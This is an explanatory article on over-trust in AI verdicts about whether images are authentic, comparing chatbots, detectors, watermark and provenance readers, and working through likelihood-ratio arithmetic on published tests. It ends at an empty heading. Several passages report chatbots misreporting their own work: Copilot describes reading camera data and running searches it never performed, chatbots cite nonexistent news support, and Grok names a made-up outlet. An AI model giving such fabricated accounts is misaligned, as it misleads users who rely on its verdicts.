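# Over-trust in AI verdicts on whether images are authentic

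## How AI tools are asked whether an image is real

Image verification means finding out whether a picture is what it appears to be. Journalists, forensic examiners and fact-checkers have long done it professionally. Since about 2025, many other people have done it too, often by asking a chatbot (a general language model that accepts images and answers in prose, such as Grok, Gemini or ChatGPT). They get back a verdict, which is an AI tool's answer that an image is authentic, altered or AI-generated, or that it does or does not show what someone claims.

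In an ordinary exchange, a user of the social network X sees a photograph of a burning apartment block, posted by an account she has never heard of and captioned with the name of a city and the words "last night". She replies to the post, tags Grok, the chatbot built into X, and types "is this real?". About a minute later, Grok answers that it is real and shows last night's strike, and she scrolls on. Such exchanges are common during wars. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the volume and reach of manipulated content in the war that began with the US–Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 far exceeded those of earlier conflicts.

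### What "is this real?" asks

Her question could mean any of these:

- The origin question: did someone generate the image with AI, or alter it in a way that changes what it shows?
- The caption question: does the image show the place, time and event that the post claims?
- The claim question: is the larger claim that the post builds on the image true?

Whether an image is authentic is a separate question from whether the post's claims are true. An authentic image is a camera recording that nobody has altered in a way that changes what it shows, so cropping or brightening usually leaves it authentic. Its caption may still be false. If a photo of a burning block was taken in a different city from the one named, or four years earlier than claimed, it is miscaptioned, meaning that it is authentic but presented as showing another place, time or event. Even if the place and date are right, the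 post may also name the army that fired the missile, which no photograph of a fire can settle. People also illustrate real events with AI-generated pictures, so a correct verdict of "AI-generated" can leave a reader doubting an event that took place.

In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on material that included a fake picture involving the airline Ryanair and a miscaptioned video about the Green Party. At first, some chatbots got the picture wrong and some got the video wrong. A perfect test for AI generation would have caught the picture but not the video, because the problem with the video was its caption.

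"Yes, it's real" may correctly answer the question about origin while the user takes it as an answer to all three questions. Whether that matters depends on how the tool reached its answer.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), a Tow Center for Digital Journalism report in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes how chatbots check photographs. The researchers gave seven chatbots ten news photographs by agency photojournalists, asked whether each was real, asked for its location, date and source, and followed the reasoning that the chatbots displayed. With the occasional exception of GPT-5, the chatbots seemed to work the same way. The model first describes the picture in words. It then writes search queries from the description, runs them on the web, refines them using the results, and composes a reply.

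One photograph in the test showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia in October 2024. Perplexity, an AI search tool, picked out a number plate with the blue European Union band, stucco walls with stone trim, and muddy brown water. It searched using these clues and correctly identified the Valencia floods, then the date, then the photographer. It did not get all three right for any of the other nine photographs. Grok used many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt with the words "Venice Beach" on it. It narrowed the location to Venice in California or Venice in Italy, then settled on floods in Italy because the rest of the scene looked European. When a chatbot got the location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too, because each step built on the one before.

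The description is the weak point because the same words can fit many pictures. A ChatGPT model mistook a photograph of a house in Morocco after the September 2023 earthquake for one of a shelled home in Kharkiv, Ukraine. The description "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. This is a very serious error for the caption question, and it happened even though nobody was trying to deceive the model.

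To judge an image's origin, a chatbot can use only how the image looks and whether a search finds a published copy. A poor search can lead to a wrong verdict, as when GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph from Gaza AI-generated because it had found no copy in the press. The verdict also depends on what other people have already written. Full Fact reports that every chatbot that had erred on the Ryanair picture and the Green Party video answered correctly after the charity published its own fact checks. This helps people who ask a week later, but there may be nothing for the search to find in the first hour.

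Users also cannot rely on a chatbot's account of how it reached its answer. Given a screenshot of a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot generated a report that described reading the file's camera data, running the picture through three reverse image search engines and consulting US copyright records. The screenshot contained no camera data, and the report concluded that the picture showed Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The model generates a line such as "a reverse image search found no match" in the same way as the rest of its reply, so the line does not establish that any search took place.

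The Tow Center ran these tests in 2025, and chatbots have changed a good deal since. GPT-5 already seemed to run a real image search sometimes, and gave working links to pages that carried the photograph. Later models may do so more consistently.

### Detectors

A detector is a classifier trained to score how likely an image is to be AI-generated or manipulated. Its only input is the image. Its developers collect many pictures that they know to be camera-made or generated, and training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output separates the two groups. The developers don't specify which features to use, and the detector comes to rely on statistical traces, most of them too faint for the eye. A camera sensor leaves a characteristic grain, for example, and image generators leave regularities in how neighbouring pixels vary together.

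A detector gives each new image a score, say between 0 and 1, and labels the image "AI-generated" if the score reaches a threshold, which the developer usually chooses. An image that scores 0.62 gets the label "AI-generated" with a threshold of 0.5 and "authentic" with a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but mislabels more authentic photographs, and raising it does the reverse. The threshold therefore depends on which error whoever set it preferred, and users can't tell this from the label alone. A score of 0.62 means a 62% chance that the image is fake only if someone has calibrated the detector so that its scores match probabilities on a similar mix of images.

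The detector doesn't see the caption, so it can't verify the place, date or event. Google opened its own detection service, aimed mainly at businesses, to selected partners in May 2026. Google says the service recognises output from other popular models as well as its own, and suggests uses including sorting feeds and preventing insurance fraud, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings AI Content Verification To Search*.

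### Watermark readers

A watermark is a hidden signal that an image generator puts into its output and that a matching detector can find. The detector tests for that particular signal rather than judging how the picture looks.

Google's watermark, SynthID, dates from 2023. In November 2025 the company opened the check to the public: users upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google AI made it (Google, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). A reviewer tried this for PetaPixel's *You Can Now Ask Google Gemini Whether an Image is AI-Generated* (2025), starting with a real photograph of a city seen through a window. Gemini replied that the image "was not created with Google AI" and that it could not confirm whether other AI tools were involved. This answer is unsatisfying but right, because a detected mark means that a participating generator very probably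 made or edited the image, while an image without one may come from a camera, a generator that does not use the mark, or a participating generator whose mark was later destroyed.

How much people can infer from a missing SynthID mark therefore depends on which companies use the system, and that has changed quickly. The PetaPixel reviewer also uploaded a picture made with ChatGPT, which had no SynthID mark because OpenAI did not use the system then. Six months later, OpenAI had adopted it and introduced its own public verification tool, as described in the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, published on 7 October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced a standalone reader that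 anyone can use. But a picture that ChatGPT made in 2024 still has no SynthID mark unless someone has since run it through a tool that adds one.

The watermark shows that AI generated *or edited* the image, so finding it does not by itself distinguish an invented scene from a retouched photograph. When the watermark detector is built into a chatbot, the reply can also combine two methods. Gemini checks for the watermark and then applies "its own reasoning", according to TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made*, and Google describes the video check the same way. With the ChatGPT picture, Gemini found no watermark and went on to point out telltale visual signs. The first part of such a reply reports a signal test and the rest is an impression that any chatbot can give, but both are written in the same even tone.

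### Provenance readers and reverse image search

A provenance record is cryptographically signed data attached to a file that states how the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from an industry body called C2PA, and its records are called Content Credentials. The camera or editing program writes an entry, ties it mathematically to the exact contents of the file, and signs it with a secret key. Software that reads the record later checks the signature and tests whether the file still matches the entry. If both checks pass, the software displays who signed and what the record contains. Google signs the output of its image models this way, and its Pixel 10 was the first smartphone with built-in support in the camera app, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026).

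The file has to match its signed record exactly. According to Google Cloud's documentation, any change made with a tool that does not follow the standard counts as tampering, and validation fails. Even a harmless crop made with such a tool would therefore cause a failure. A valid signature establishes who vouches for the image, but the documentation leaves the recipient to decide whether to trust that source. Files often have no record, because people can strip it out, and the checking tool then has nothing to report either way.

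Reverse image search is older and simpler than any of these tools. Services such as TinEye and Google's image search reduce a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns to a digital fingerprint and look for the same fingerprint in an index of images from the web. A chatbot instead looks for pages that fit a description of the picture, which makes a large difference in practice. For the Valencia photograph, Google's tool led straight to news articles that had run it, many with the photographer's credit. If a search finds a copy from 2022, a caption saying the picture was taken last night is false. But the method works only for images that are already online. A photograph that a bystander posted ten minutes ago has no earlier copies, so a chatbot's reasoning from street signs and vegetation can be more useful, at least as a source of leads.

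Side by side, the tools cover different ground:

| Tool | Works from | Origin question | Caption question | Claim question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A description of the image, plus web pages | By appearance and by published copies | By searching | By searching |
| Detector | Traces in the pixels | Yes, as a score | No | No |
| Watermark reader | A hidden signal | For participating generators only | No | No |
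| Provenance reader | A signed record | Where a valid record survives | In part, if the camera recorded time and place | No |
| Reverse image search | Copies in an index | Indirectly, by finding the original | Yes, if earlier copies are online | Only through the articles it finds |

Only the chatbot attempts every column, which is much of its appeal to someone who has one vague question and does not want to choose between tools.

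### How many people ask, and what they get

Most of what researchers know about the practice comes from X, because requests to Grok there are public posts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The figure to use is the 1,555,275 requests in the newest version, from September 2026, as reported by Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?*. The total was 1,671,841 in February 2026, while Indicator, a publication that reports on fact-checking, gave almost 1.4 million from the same project. Both earlier totals came with an estimate that such requests made up 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots.

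Few of these requests seem to be about images. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of fact-checking queries to Grok from January and February 2026, 47,899 in all, and used a language model to sort Grok's replies by what was in dispute. Of the answered queries, 89.8% were about a stated fact, 4.6% were about whether someone had said the words in a quotation, and about 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. The last category includes AI-generated, doctored and miscaptioned material, so it doesn't separate questions about origin from questions about captions.

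The 5% is probably too low. The sample contains only queries with the phrases "is this true", "is this correct", "factcheck this" or "fact-check this". Someone who doubts a photograph is more likely to type "is this real?" or "is this AI?", and the search would have missed both. Even at 5%, a tenfold larger population would include roughly 24,000 requests about images and footage in two months, to one chatbot on one platform. Private use is far larger. ETV Bharat reports that people had used Gemini's watermark check 50 million times by May 2026. Every use concerned an image, a video or a sound file.

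Grok usually gives a fast and definite answer. The median delay in Wack and Warren's sample was 59 seconds. Among the posts that got an answer, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to give a verdict on 2.1%. Excluding the mixed and declined cases, it rated 51.4% of posts true. People who doubt a post therefore seem about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something false, so wrongly labelling a post fake can do as much damage here as wrongly labelling one real.

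However, that near-even split is based on Grok's own verdicts, some of which are wrong. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. Among those it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Wack and Warren point out that two models that err in the same direction will agree without being right. The comparison is even weaker for images, because Perplexity received only the text of each post and, at most, a note that a picture or video was attached.

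The answers also give the reader little to follow up. Only 30.4% of them named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict without any support. Readers often see no other check on the post. On X, volunteers in the Community Notes programme write corrections that appear under a post once enough raters of differing views find them helpful. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about ever displayed such a note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first query.

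Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, in many languages, and had a language model label the purpose of each. Verification, which included questions such as "Is this real?", accounted for 17.8%. That is more than double the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues found, probably because the two teams defined the category and chose their samples differently. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, so a typical verdict reaches few people besides the person who asked. In the sample, 76.8% of users asked Grok only one question, which gave them little chance to learn how often it is wrong.

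These small audiences still matter because the answers change what people believe. An earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?* reported a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which seeing an AI fact-check shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

It is harder to tell from these data whether the answers deserve that influence. For the newest version of their study, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain, and compared their ratings with Grok's. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. The earlier version used 100 posts and found 54.5% agreement for Grok against 64.0% among the fact-checkers, a gap that the researchers called significant but that nearly disappeared in the newest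 version. These figures measure agreement, and the professionals often disagreed with each other, so Grok was not necessarily wrong in the 42% of cases where its verdict didn't match. If the 188 posts resemble the ones that Wack and Warren sampled, about nine in ten depended on a stated fact, so the comparison is very weak evidence about photographs.

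## How much evidence an AI verdict provides

When a tool labels a photograph fake, the user should become more suspicious of it. How much more depends on how often the tool labels authentic images fake, how often it labels fakes authentic, and how common fakes are among the images people check with it. Bayes' rule combines these rates to give the probability that the photograph is fake, which is often far from what the tool's advertised accuracy would suggest.

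### From error rates to odds

The calculation uses four quantities:

- Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the tool flags as fake.
- Specificity is the share of authentic images that the tool clears.
- The base rate is the share of fakes among the images that people are checking.
- The likelihood ratio of a verdict is how many times more probable that verdict is if the image is fake than if it is authentic.

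Odds compare the chance that an image is fake with the chance that it is authentic, so a 50% suspicion is odds of 1 to 1 and a 10% suspicion is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is then a single multiplication:

*odds of a fake after the verdict = odds of a fake before it × likelihood ratio of the verdict*

A ratio above 1 raises the suspicion that the image is fake, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the tool gives that verdict to authentic images and fakes at the same rate, so the verdict provides no evidence.

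If a detector flags 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic images (figures assumed for simple arithmetic), the likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The verdict therefore multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 18. When half of the images are fakes, the odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1, and a "fake" verdict is right about 95% of the time. When a tenth are fakes, the odds rise from 1:9 to 18:9, and the verdict is right about 67% of the time. When one in a hundred is a fake, the odds rise from 1:99 to only 18:99, and the verdict is right about 15% of the time.

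If 10 of 1,000 images are fakes, the detector flags 9 of them, along with about 50 of the 990 authentic ones. So about 50 of the roughly 59 flagged images are real photographs. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but it is now checking far more authentic images.

An "authentic" verdict from the same detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. With the same assumed error rates, the two verdicts fare like this:

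| Fakes among the images checked | "Fake" verdict is right | "Authentic" verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 51% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 99.9% |

When someone checks mostly ordinary photographs, many of the "fake" verdicts will be wrong. For a fact-checker working through a hoax campaign, where nearly every image is fake, about half of the "authentic" verdicts will be wrong.

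It's hard to know which row applies to a given user. The near-even split in Grok's verdicts doesn't help much, because it comes mostly from disputes over stated facts. A platform that scans every upload presumably belongs near the bottom of the table, and a person who asks only about pictures that already look odd belongs higher up. For a single image, the starting odds should also reflect what the user already knows, such as who posted it and whether other reports are consistent with it.

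A detector doesn't take the caption as input, so its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 for whether the image is miscaptioned, which means it provides no evidence either way.

### When a watermark is found, and when it isn't

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence that an image is fake than finding none is that it is authentic. Suppose that 30% of fakes carry a mark that a watermark reader can find, and that the reader wrongly reports a mark on one authentic image in 10,000. Finding a mark then has a likelihood ratio of 3,000, which raises a 1% probability that the image is fake to about 97%. Finding no mark has a ratio of about 0.70, because 70% of fakes and practically all authentic images produce that result, so it lowers a 50% probability only to about 41%.

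A missing mark lowers a 50% suspicion that an image is fake to below 10% only if nearly nine in ten fakes carry a readable mark. Fakes can lose their marks before they reach the user, so the share that still have one by then is lower than the share that had one when they left the generator. The share is probably lower still among fakes that do harm, because people who want to deceive have a reason to strip the mark or choose a generator that doesn't add one.

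Provenance records have the same weakness. For *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter at The Decoder saved a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in two ways. Using the site's download button kept the signed record of the clip's origin, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it.

### Chatbots in August 2025 and January 2026

In August 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* published a Tow Center test of seven chatbots on ten press photographs. Across 280 queries, only 14 answers correctly gave the location, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, did so just over a quarter of the time. The slower "deep research" modes produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones.

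Every chatbot called at least one of the ten authentic photographs AI-generated. The worst, a ChatGPT model called o4-mini-high that OpenAI had promoted for its visual reasoning, mislabeled six. At that error rate, even if the model caught every fake, its "AI-generated" verdict would be only about 1.7 times (1 / 0.6) as probable for a fake as for an authentic photograph. That would raise a 50% suspicion that an image is fake to a little over 60%.

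Ten photographs is a very small sample, though, and the researchers chose events that often attract misinformation, so the false alarm rate on everyday pictures may be much lower. The test also included no fakes, so it didn't measure sensitivity, and a chatbot that answered "real" every time would have had a perfect score.

In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini only on AI-generated videos. They did the test for NewsGuard, a media analysis company. They used Sora to make 20 videos, each illustrating a claim that NewsGuard had already established as false, and removed Sora's visible logo from a copy of each with a free online tool. They then uploaded both versions to each chatbot and asked of each video "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Each chatbot received 40 prompts about the videos with the logo and 40 about those without it.

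| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Chomnalez and Marchl counted a refusal to answer as a failure, so these numbers somewhat overstate how often the chatbots called a fake authentic. Some of the errors were still serious. ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted as real a video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, and claimed that news sources supported it. Grok attributed a marked video about fighter jets to "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist.

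Every video was fake, so the test measured only sensitivity, but that is enough to show that these chatbots' failure to flag a video is little evidence that it is authentic. Grok caught 2 fakes in 40. Even if it never wrongly flagged authentic footage, any answer other than "AI-generated" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and would lower a 50% suspicion that a video is fake to 49%. The same calculation for Gemini gives 44%. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated", but ChatGPT's responses included this disclosure in 2.5% of the tests.

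Gemini did much better on images with a detectable signal. Chomnalez and Marchl gave it five images from Google's generator with the visible marks removed, and it identified all five, as expected of a tool that reads Google's hidden watermark.

### Newer models and unaided people

Both of those tests are dated, and neither compares the AI's verdicts with what users could have worked out by looking, which is the comparison that matters most to them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, measured how well people judge faces by eye. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 adults each judged 20 portraits, half of them real photographs and half generated by ChatGPT or Google's Imagen 3. On average they were right 85.2% of the time. People on computers were 3.65 percentage points more accurate than people on phones, and accuracy fell with age in both groups.

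The same two researchers and others then tested 19 chatbot models on the portraits under nearly identical conditions. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that the best of the 14 models from June 2026 only matched adults in their 20s and 30s. About four weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their 20s and 65.9% for people in their 60s.

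When the team repeated the test with different example images, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal average scores (91.9% and 92.1%). However, the two models made different kinds of errors, so their verdicts provide very different evidence. In the main run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged one of the 66 real photographs and missed 17 of the 132 AI portraits. Claude Fable 5 wrongly flagged 15 of the real photographs but missed none of the AI portraits.

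An "AI-generated" verdict from GPT-5.6 Sol has a likelihood ratio of nearly 60, though this rests on a single false alarm. The same verdict from Claude Fable 5 has a ratio of 4.4. If a user starts with a 10% suspicion that an image is AI-generated, the verdict raises it to about 86% when it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol and about 33% when it comes from Claude Fable 5. A "real" verdict is stronger evidence from Claude Fable 5, where it is close to conclusive on these portraits, than from GPT-5.6 Sol, where it lowers a 50% suspicion to about 12%. A user who knew only that both models score about 92% could not know that their verdicts differ in this way.

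People had no such lean. They cleared 85.7% of the real photographs and caught 84.7% of the AI portraits.

The conditions in these studies were easy. The portraits were clean files from July 2025 generators, and the labelled images had been public online since August 2025, so some models may have seen them in training. People do much worse on harder material. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged five-second silent clips of people speaking. They identified 52.6% of the clips from seven recent video generators as fake and 76.0% of the real clips as real. A verdict of fake on such a clip therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, which raises a 50% probability that the clip is fake to 69%. With one open-source generator that animated the first frame of a real video, the volunteers called 25.2% of its clips fake,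 against 24.0% of the real ones, so their verdicts on those clips provided almost no evidence.

In *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), 31 hearing participants reached 88.0% accuracy and wrongly flagged 11.2% of authentic clips as fake. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants wrongly flagged 29.7%. The clips had sound, and the fakes were existing recordings altered with changes such as swapped faces or new lip movements, which can leave a mismatch between the changed part and the rest. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave 271 people and a set of detectors the same silent clips. People did poorly against the best fakes, and so did many of the detectors.

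What people can do alone thus runs from quite good to nothing, depending on the material. The same is true of the tools.

### Images that had really circulated

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Ant Group and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a more realistic test. The researchers followed news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media to collect 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that people had posted or published. Human reviewers confirmed each one from evidence such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. The researchers added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects and ran 24 tools on all the images. Ten were detectors, six were language models specialised for forensic work, and eight were general models of the kind that chatbots run on. The general models received only the image and a request for a verdict.

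Since the test has both fakes and authentic images, it allows real likelihood ratios. The table gives the error rates for six of the tools after the researchers had cropped away the surrounding post, with the ratios and updated suspicions calculated from them:

| Tool | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio of "fake" | 50% suspicion after "fake" | 50% suspicion after "authentic" |
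|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 | 97% | 29% |
| Kimi K3 (general) | 57.3% | 3.1% | 18 | 95% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general) | 40.5% | 1.7% | 24 | 96% | 38% |
| B-Free (detector) | 36.3% | 3.1% | 12 | 92% | 40% |
| FakeVLM (specialised) | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1.3 | 57% | 40% |
| PGC (detector) | 15.5% | 14.6% | 1.1 | 52% | 50% |

A "fake" verdict from the best general models was strong evidence, but an "authentic" verdict was weak evidence. If a user thinks an image is 50% likely to be fake and Gemini then calls it authentic, she should still think there is nearly a three in ten chance that it is fake. An "authentic" verdict from GPT-5.6 Sol provides barely more evidence than the missing watermark in the assumed example above. This weakness matters because people are most likely to share a picture after being told it is real.

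The high likelihood ratios are uncertain. Gemini's ratio is based on only 10 false alarms in 638 photographs, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70. Even a ratio of 38 would raise a 1% suspicion that an image is inauthentic to only 28%.

FakeVLM caught more fakes than any other tool in the test, but its verdicts provide very little evidence because it also flagged half of the genuine photographs. PGC flagged genuine photographs almost as often as fakes.

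General models beat detectors on average in the tests by Yu and colleagues. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) found a different order in *VendorBench-100*, which used 100 images that they chose to be difficult. Five commercial detection services did best, followed by language models and then by most of the open-source detectors. The two results may well be compatible, because Yu and colleagues tested research detectors rather than commercial services. Neither result shows that one kind of tool is simply better.

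### Why a published accuracy figure does not carry over

GPT-5.6 Sol caught 87% of the AI portraits in the test by Kim and colleagues and 40.5% of the fakes in the test by Yu and colleagues. Part of the gap may be because the portrait test began with four labelled examples. Most published figures describe a tool's performance on a particular collection of images, so they may not apply to a user's image, which comes from somewhere else.

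Some accuracy figures are misleading even for the images they were measured on. Of the 100 images that Deshmukh and colleagues used, 79 were fakes, so a program that answered "fake" every time would be 79% accurate but have a likelihood ratio of 1. A plain accuracy figure combines sensitivity, specificity and the test's base rate, so readers can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it alone. Deshmukh and colleagues also found that some tools ranked fakes above authentic images quite well but had poorly set default thresholds, which made their verdicts worse than the underlying scores.

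Test collections can also contain accidental clues to which images are AI-generated. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors do on images in the wild, and mentions a shortcut in the metadata of Chameleon, a collection of realistic AI images. A detector that has learned such a shortcut will score well only on files that contain it.

A new generator may leave traces that were absent from a detector's training data. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors, all trained on a dataset from 2019. Each detector's score is how often it ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. The nine scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on a collection of face swaps and animated faces, but between 44.0% and 69.7% when averaged across the seven recent generators. Scores varied even more on individual generators. One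 detector scored 92.9% on one generator and 26.7% on another, where it usually ranked the real clips as more suspicious.

Retraining a detector can improve it, but not reliably. When the researchers retrained their best detector on clips from one new generator, its average score across all the generators rose from 76.0% to 82.3%. Retraining on clips from a different new generator lowered it to 72.3%.

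Chatbots also have trouble identifying AI-made faces. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six chatbot models, and the best, GPT-5.2, had a mean accuracy of 78.8%. The models did worst on faces from Gemini 3, which they identified only 50.4% of the time on average.

**Compression, resizing and screenshots.** An image has usually been through several apps before it reaches a user, and each may have shrunk or recompressed it. This removes some of the traces that detectors rely on and adds others. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1.43 million images, built with 42 generators, in which test images went through up to five kinds of processing in sequence. On the hardest set of processed images, the best conventional off-the-shelf detector rated a fake image as more likely to be fake than an authentic one 55% of the time. Training on the collection raised the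 best result to 75%.

Most of the loss came from false alarms on real images. Ordinary handling of a photograph can therefore make a detector more likely to call it fake, so someone checking a much-forwarded picture from a war zone should give a "fake" verdict less weight than the detector's published specificity suggests. The Tow Center's researchers similarly found that chatbots sometimes called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the reverse.

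Recent phones process pictures heavily, and what a detector treats as a normal photograph depends on its training images. *SSAFE* (2026) compared detectors trained on four different collections, using real images that included high-resolution pictures from recent smartphones. The share of real images correctly classified as real ranged from 29.7% to 98.3%, so the detector at the low end wrongly flagged about seven in ten.

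A tool's average sensitivity is a poor guide to whether it will detect a small edit, which leaves most of a photograph's pixels as the camera recorded them. Yu and colleagues found the originals of 20 AI-edited pictures. In 17 of these cases, most of the tools accepted both versions as authentic. One edited picture, with two parked vehicles removed, had served as evidence that someone had cleared a fire hazard outside a storefront. None of the 24 tools rejected this picture while accepting the original.

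For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues could compare the original post with a crop of the picture alone. Cropping lowered the share of fakes that the general models caught by an average of 12.8 percentage points, and by 27.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop was largest for 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a video still of a train because it carried a Sora watermark, but accepted the crop without the watermark as plausible news footage. Detectors mostly improved with cropping, probably because the crops contained less text and fewer interface elements. So a user who crops a screenshot before asking a chatbot may remove the best evidence in it.

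In the first hours after an event, when most people are asking, a chatbot's sensitivity is probably lower than the benchmark figure. The general models did well on the benchmark partly because they could draw on knowledge of the world. Shown a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi K3 found faults in the letters and flames, and also pointed out that the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same picture by its lighting and terrain and accepted it. Such knowledge takes time to reach a model, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may already have encountered the circulating images themselves. A chatbot has neither advantage when an event has just happened.

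An AI's verdict on the same image can change for reasons unrelated to the image. Kim and colleagues ran their test six times with different labelled examples before the questions. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, partly because of the examples and partly because of randomness in the models. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest share, at 11.4%.

The reasons a chatbot gives also add little evidence to a doubtful verdict. Models in that study often cited skin that looked too smooth. Answers that gave this reason were right more often than usual when the portrait was AI-generated, by 24.4 percentage points, but less often than usual when it was a real photograph, by 77.6 points. The models mostly mention smoothness when they have answered "AI" and naturalness when they have answered "real", regardless of which is true. Some of the more specific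 observations did provide a little extra information, and the stated confidence of the July 2026 models was somewhat higher when they were right. But a fluent explanation mostly restates the verdict, so a user who counts it as additional evidence will be more certain than the error rates justify.

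## What counts as trusting a verdict too much

A user over-trusts a verdict when she is more confident in it than the tool's reliability on that kind of question warrants. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that an image is fake, and Gemini 3.8 Flash then calls it authentic. Given the error rates that Yu and colleagues measured, she should lower her estimate to 29%. If she lowers it to 2%, she over-trusts the verdict, and if she stays at 50%, she gives it too little weight. Because over-trust depends on how confident she is, it doesn't follow from the verdict being wrong or from her having acted on it.

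### Trust, reliance and calibration

A user trusts a tool to the extent that she expects its verdicts to be right and is willing to take the risk that they are not. She relies on it when she acts on a verdict, for example by sharing the picture, deleting it or repeating the verdict as her own answer. She can rely on a verdict without trusting it much. An editor near a deadline may drop a photograph because a detector flagged it, even though she thinks the detector is probably wrong, because printing a fake would be worse for her than leaving out a real picture.

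The distinction comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in this field studied pilots and plant operators long before chatbots existed. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". In a 2004 review, Lee and See treated trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it, and called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do.

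Calibration can be judged only over many verdicts. A user who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred verdicts is calibrated if about ninety are right. Calibration can also vary with the type of question. If someone has learned that Gemini reads Google's watermark reliably and is just as confident in its opinion about where a photograph was taken, she trusts it too much on the location, even if her confidence about the watermark is justified.

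*Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this vocabulary to deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings meant to deceive. It also adopts a distinction between acting on an alarm and not acting when there is none. For images, this is the distinction between believing a "fake" verdict and believing an "authentic" one. A person can over-trust one and under-trust the other.

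Several related terms describe how people come to accept a verdict:

- Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence.
- Complacency is monitoring a tool too little, given how often it fails.
- Cognitive offloading is handing mental work to something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a chatbot. A newer term, cognitive surrender, covers adopting an AI's answer without forming one's own.

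Any of these habits can lead to over-trust, but none of them is itself over-trust. Asking a chatbot about a photograph is offloading even if the user gives the reply the weight it deserves. A careful person who reasons correctly from a detector's reported 99% accuracy will still over-trust it if that figure came from easy test images.

### Four cases

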